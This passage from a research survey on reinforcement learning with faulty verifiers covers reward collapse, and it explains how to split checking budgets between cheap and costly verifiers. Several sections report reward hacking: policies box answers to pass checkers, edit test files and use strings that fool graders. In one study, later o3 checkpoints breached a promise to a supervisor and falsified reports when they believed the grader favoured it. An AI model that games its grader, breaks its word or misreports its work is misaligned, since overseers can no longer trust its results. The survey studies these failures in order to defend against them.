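Longer runs on larger datasets have gone badly. A study in the survey tested several rewards that come only from the policy itself, and all of them eventually caused collapse, even the most stable by roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-voting run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. A policy can maximise this reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct, and once all its answers agree, it has no signal to correct mistakes.

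Average accuracy can hide the early damage. In another study, three models together lost 21.6% of problems during training and gained only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. They had probably become more consistent on problems they usually solved, while losing the ability to solve problems they had previously solved only occasionally. A few outside checks can prevent much of this damage.

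### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

A grader's accuracy in an audit roughly indicates whether it is usable. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But they also describe a checklist grader that trained better policies than specialised reward models did, despite being less accurate on a standard benchmark.

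One reason is that the grader sees far more answers in training than in an audit, so training is more likely to expose a weakness. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 has a form that always fools the grader. An audit of 2,000 wrong answers would have an 18% chance of including one. The runs in *From Accuracy to Robustness* sampled 8,192 answers per batch. If half of them were wrong, the first five batches would have an 87% chance of including one. After 450 batches, the policy would have written about 3.7 million answers.

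Each time the grader accepts a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more likely. The effect is strongest on hard questions, where an answer that is the only one accepted gets the largest advantage. The policy therefore produces more of the errors that the grader misses, and the grader's error rate measured on the policy's earlier outputs no longer applies.

Wrong rejections can become rarer during training, because the policy can learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in a box so that Math-Verify would accept them. This may be why xVerify's much better classification brought such a small gain. But a policy cannot avoid every wrong rejection. In Xu and colleagues' runs, about 20% of all answers were correct but rejected by the rule, and by the end of training the rule had rejected at least one correct answer on about half of the questions.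 Many of these rejections probably came from reference answers that the rule could not handle, so changing the format of the policy's answers would not fix them.

Zhang's audit predicted errors during training much better. Tasks whose original tests wrongly passed the most programs before training were mostly the tasks where the policy later earned reward for programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The prediction worked because the policy's mistakes changed little during training.

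### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

A policy can learn a particular trick without any concept of a grader. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, so it could adapt to a new grader without discovering each weakness by trial and error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and tests whether it increases during reinforcement learning.

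Researchers studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They could not detect reward-seeking from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. They therefore gave the models false beliefs that put the grader's criteria in conflict with the developer's wishes.

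Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they needed a certain tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

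| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed what it believed the grader wanted much more closely. A second test, in which the models could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The team also tested harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Choices between two parties other than the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

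The increase was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not compare o3 with a model trained using better verifiers, so the study cannot show whether verifier errors caused the increase.

Another of their tests addresses that question more directly. It used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. In tests of coding style, changing what gpt-oss-120b believed about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points. The researchers did not compare these results with models trained the same way with test files they couldn't edit,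 so some of the increase could come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the hacking.

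## Dividing a checking budget between cheap and costly verifiers

A developer can score every output with a cheap verifier and pay for a costly verdict only where it is worth the price. The hybrids that pair a rule-based answer checker with a model grader send every answer the checker rejects to the grader and never recheck an answer it accepts. This works well when the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the cheap verifier wrongly accepts some outputs and wrongly rejects others, the developer can accept or reject each output on the cheap score, or pay for the costly verdict.

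### When a costly verdict is worth its price

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best strategy for this decision. The cheap verifier gives each output a score w between 0 and 1, and the costly verdict counts as the truth. With the price of a costly check set at 1, the average cost per output is

share of outputs checked + λ₁ × FPR + λ₂ × FNR

The two error rates count only mistakes made without a costly check, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ reflect how much each kind of mistake matters to the developer.

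Suppose the cheap scores are *calibrated*, which means that 80% of the outputs scoring 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Each option then has a known expected cost:

- checking costs 1;
- accepting costs a × (1 − w), where a is λ₁ divided by the share of outputs that are wrong;
- rejecting costs b × w, where b is λ₂ divided by the share of outputs that are correct.

Accepting is cheaper than checking when w is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting is cheaper when w is below 1/b. The best strategy is therefore to use the costly check only when w falls between these two thresholds.

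For example, suppose half the outputs are correct, and the developer gives wrong acceptance a weight of 5 and wrong rejection a weight of 2. Then a is 10 and b is 4, so one wrong acceptance is as bad as spending the cost of ten checks, and one wrong rejection is as bad as spending the cost of four. The developer should accept an output when its probability of being correct is above 0.9, reject it when the probability is below 0.25, and pay for the costly verifier's verdict in between.

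| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Check |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

The middle range narrows as the costly check becomes more expensive. If the check cost 2.86 instead of 1, the thresholds would meet at 0.71, and at any cost above 2.86 the check would never be worth running.

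Calibration puts the thresholds in the right place, but the saving depends on *sharpness*, which is how often scores fall near 0 or 1. A verifier that scores every output 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in this example but saves nothing, because the developer has to check every output. If another verifier scores 40% of outputs at 0.95, 40% at 0.05, and the rest at 0.5, the developer checks only the last 20%, and the average cost falls from 1 to 0.48, including the cost of the remaining errors.

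Poor calibration can turn the saving into a loss. If only 70% of outputs scoring above 0.9 are correct, accepting one costs 3 on average, three times the cost of the check that would have caught the error.

### Adjusting the thresholds as verdicts arrive

Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that does not assume calibration. The developer sets a target for each error rate, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds whenever it receives a verdict from the costly verifier. When the verdict shows that an output was wrong, the accept threshold moves up if the output scored above it and down if the output scored below it. With a 5% target, the threshold tends to settle where 5% of wrong outputs score above it. Correct outputs move the reject threshold in the same way.

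The algorithm also has to check some confident cases at random. If nearly every output scored above the accept threshold, an algorithm without random checks would accept them all, get no verdicts on them from the costly verifier and never discover that many were wrong. If it checks one in ten confident acceptances, it gives each of those verdicts ten times the weight, so that each also represents the nine it skipped. Cai and colleagues' rechecking of a sample of rejected answers serves a similar purpose.

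Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay near their targets for any sequence of outputs, but the guarantee is loose. With 10,000 wrong outputs, a step size of 0.05 and a 10% chance of checking a confident case, it allows the false positive rate to exceed its target by about 10 percentage points. With a 1% chance, it allows about 33 points. The algorithm did much better on problems from MATH, where its final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3% for a target of 5%.

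The table shows its savings on Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time.

| Strategy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer costly checks and solved almost as many puzzles. Tightening the targets to 0.1% raised the number of checks to 3.31 but solved no additional puzzles.

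The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 costly checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. The cheap verifier's scores were also closer to 0.5, the most uncertain score, on these problems. They differed from it by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.47 on easy problems and a maximum of 0.5.

The algorithm uses only the score and controls only the average error rates, so it could meet a 5% target overall while accepting most of the wrong answers to one kind of question. Kiyani and colleagues tested it only on question answering, with a model that did not learn from the verdicts.

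### Checking some steps of a coding agent

A coding agent may take dozens of actions to fix one bug, and a developer can check all, some or none of them. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action an agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the agent generates alternatives, and the small model picks the best. Scoring takes few resources, so most of the extra cost comes from generating alternatives.

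The table compares strategies for two agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to running the same agent without checks.

| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, untrained small model picks | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Every step, agent's own model picks | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
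| Three full attempts, agent's own model picks | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| SWE-VERIFIER, under 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Checking only some steps took much less computation than checking every step and gave better results. On a subset of 202 tasks, one version of the small model resolved 72.3% when it compared alternative actions at 0.5% of steps, 67.2% when it did so at every step, and 68.5% with no checks. Checking every step probably did worse because each comparison can replace a good action with a worse one.

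Which steps were checked also mattered. In single preliminary runs on all 500 tasks, checking every fifth step gave 75.0%, while checking only the final phase of each task (about 4% of steps) gave 76.6%.

The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving. For MiniMax-M2.7 it is about nine tasks, and the scores without checks varied by about 1.4 points between runs. One version compared alternatives only about once every five tasks and still appeared to gain 1.5 points, so part of the gain may be chance. Zou and colleagues also chose the score threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the same 500 tasks, though they did not tune it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted the small model's running cost as zero.

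These results also concern an agent in use. During training, an unchecked wrong verdict would change what the policy does next as well.

### A true oracle on some training steps

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional exact checks could make training with an exploitable verifier succeed. In their arithmetic experiments, they used the exploitable verifier on most training steps and an exact check on the rest.

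With an exact check every ten steps, models that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, and they eventually came close to the result of clean training. Collapse still happened, only slightly more slowly, and preventing it required an exact check every second step.

The standard run had 500 steps with 256 answers each, so an exact check every ten steps requires 12,800 true verdicts, and one every second step requires 64,000. If people supplied the verdicts at $1.25 each, checking every ten steps would cost $16,000 and checking every second step would cost $80,000.

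In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once that verifier accepted every answer, its steps gave no training signal, and the policy learned only from the exact checks. This explains why a few exact checks could repair a plateau, but nine steps in ten used compute on answers that taught the policy almost nothing.

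In a collapse, the faulty verifier's steps do harm because they reward a behaviour that interferes with solving the task. At the start of training, an honest attempt by Qwen3-1.7B solved the problem and earned a reward only about 20% of the time, while an answer with the trigger earned one on at least nine steps in ten. An exact check every second step reduces the trigger's success rate to little more than half. That fits the earlier finding that the models did not exploit the "python" trigger when it worked only 50% of the time.

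### Buying labels for some problems

A developer without reference answers can reward answers that match the majority, but longer training runs tend to collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether having true answers for 20% of the problems could prevent this. A rule can check every response to a problem using its one true answer.

The value of a label depends on how much it changes the advantages. If the majority is right, the label changes nothing. Suppose seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer and one is correct. Majority voting gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one −2.65. The true label reverses these to −0.38 and +2.65, so majority voting was pushing every response in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues call the distance between the two sets of advantages the *corrective advantage gap*. In this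 example it is 5.7, the largest possible value for eight responses. If all eight responses are wrong, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.8, because the label removes the incorrect advantages but there is no correct response to reinforce.

The gap can't be calculated before buying the label, so their method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict it from signals such as the distribution of answers, the length of responses and the policy's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority answer on the problems where that answer looks most reliable. Among the others, it buys labels where the predicted gap is largest and drops the rest. Kiyani and colleagues' strategy has much the same three options.

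The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority answers only) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by the actual gap, majority answers for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
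| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE stabilised training and closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. Randomly chosen labels did not prevent collapse and barely changed the scores, since a label for one problem does not correct a wrong majority answer to another.

Choosing problems by how much the policy's answers disagreed did not prevent collapse either. In the example above, seven of the eight responses agree, so this method would probably skip a problem where the label is most valuable. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm checks confident cases for the same reason.

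Dropping doubtful problems seems to matter as much as choosing the right labels. When Wang and colleagues removed all the problems that had only majority answers, four other ways of choosing labels, including random choice, all worked better, even with a fifth of the data. The wrong majority answers had hurt training more than the right ones had helped.

More labels brought further gains. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.

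### One proof per group of answers

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses its costly verifier, a Lean prover, only on the policy's most common answer in each group of responses, and rewards that answer if the proof succeeds. A group of eight responses therefore needs one proof attempt instead of up to eight.

Deciding what to do when the prover finds no proof is harder, because the answer may be wrong, or the translation into Lean or the proof search may have failed. JURY-RL gives the unproved majority answer a small penalty and favours the more common of the remaining answers. The table compares this approach with others by average score on nine benchmarks.

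| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JURY-RL's method | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| No reward for any answer | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Reward for a randomly chosen answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Reward for the majority answer anyway | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| *Comparison: majority voting without proofs* | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| *Comparison: true reference answers* | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

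JURY-RL matched training with true reference answers on all three models, even though its proof check makes errors. A model judge without references had higher recall than the proof check (96.1% against 88.0%) but lower precision (75.9% against 84.5%). Policies trained with the judge scored 1.0 to 2.3 points lower than those trained with JURY-RL.

The averages were equal, but scores on individual benchmarks differed. With Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL scored 4.6 and 3.8 points lower than training on the true answers on two years of AIME problems. A 4.9-point lead on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, offset most of this gap.

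By the paper's own formula, rewarding the majority answer whether or not there is a proof is the same as majority voting without proofs, yet in the table it scored up to 7.3 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to reinforcing an unverified majority, but plain majority voting does that too. Either the two versions differed in some other way or results vary a great deal between runs. If they vary that much, the close match with true answers could be partly luck.

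### Using a weak check as extra votes

The outside check does not always have to be accurate. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each response's reasoning into a short Python program, run it and compare the result with the response's answer. Responses that pass get extra votes in the count that decides the majority answer.

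According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed this check were correct. Even so, the extra votes improved on plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Liao and colleagues report average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points across five small models. Using the same check as a hard filter made results worse.

A made-up example with 16 responses per problem shows how both can happen. Let a response that passes count as five votes.

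| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 6 share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, 6 are wrong and all different | 10 are correct, 6 are wrong and all different |
| Responses that pass the check | 2 correct, 4 of the different wrong ones | 1 wrong |
| Plain majority | Wrong, 6 votes to 4 | Correct, 10 votes to 1 |
| Extra votes | Correct, 12 votes to 6 | Correct, 10 votes to 5 |
| Only passing responses vote | Correct, 2 votes to 1 | Wrong, 1 vote to 0 |

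Only two of the seven passing responses are correct, so the check's precision is 29%. The extra votes still help on problem A, because the wrong responses that pass give different answers. On problem B, the large correct majority outweighs the check's mistake, while a hard filter discards all ten correct responses.

This method would fail if the check often passed the same wrong answer that most responses gave. The language model that writes the programs may misinterpret a question in the same way as the policy, and its program would then pass the wrong answer.

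### How much checking is enough

In these training experiments, a small share of verdicts from costly verifiers was enough when the cheap verifiers' verdicts were mostly right or had little effect. CARE drops problems it classifies as unreliable, and JURY-RL withholds the reward from majority answers that have not been proved. In the plateaus that Egashira and colleagues observed, the faulty verifier had stopped providing any signal.

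For random errors, the theory of Youden's J gives a rough estimate of the share needed. If an oracle replaces a randomly chosen share s of the verdicts, the combined verifier has

J = s + (1 − s) × J of the cheap verifier

A cheap verifier with a J of 0.5 already points training in the right direction without an oracle, and replacing 10% of its verdicts with the oracle's raises J only to 0.55. A slightly misleading verifier with a J of −0.1 needs true verdicts on just over 9% of answers to make J positive, and one with a J of −0.5 needs them on just over a third.

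Such an estimate becomes unreliable if the policy can trigger errors in the cheap verifier, because the verifier's J falls as the policy learns to trigger them. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm could in principle adapt to this, since its guarantee holds even when outputs depend on earlier verdicts. Suppose the policy learned to write wrong answers that always got the cheap verifier's highest score. The random checks would expose them, and the accept threshold would rise until no score exceeded it. Every answer not rejected would then go to the costly verifier. This would bring the error rate back under control but lose most of the saving.

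It may be cheaper to use the costly verifier's verdicts to repair the cheap verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of leaky unit tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. Repair works well when the faults are specific to particular tasks, because the repaired suite still works each time the policy returns to that task.

A model grader is harder to repair. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that fooled a grader and then trained the grader to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the eight runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. But a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired graders 9% to 31% of the time, so a policy that found one of them could restart the problem.
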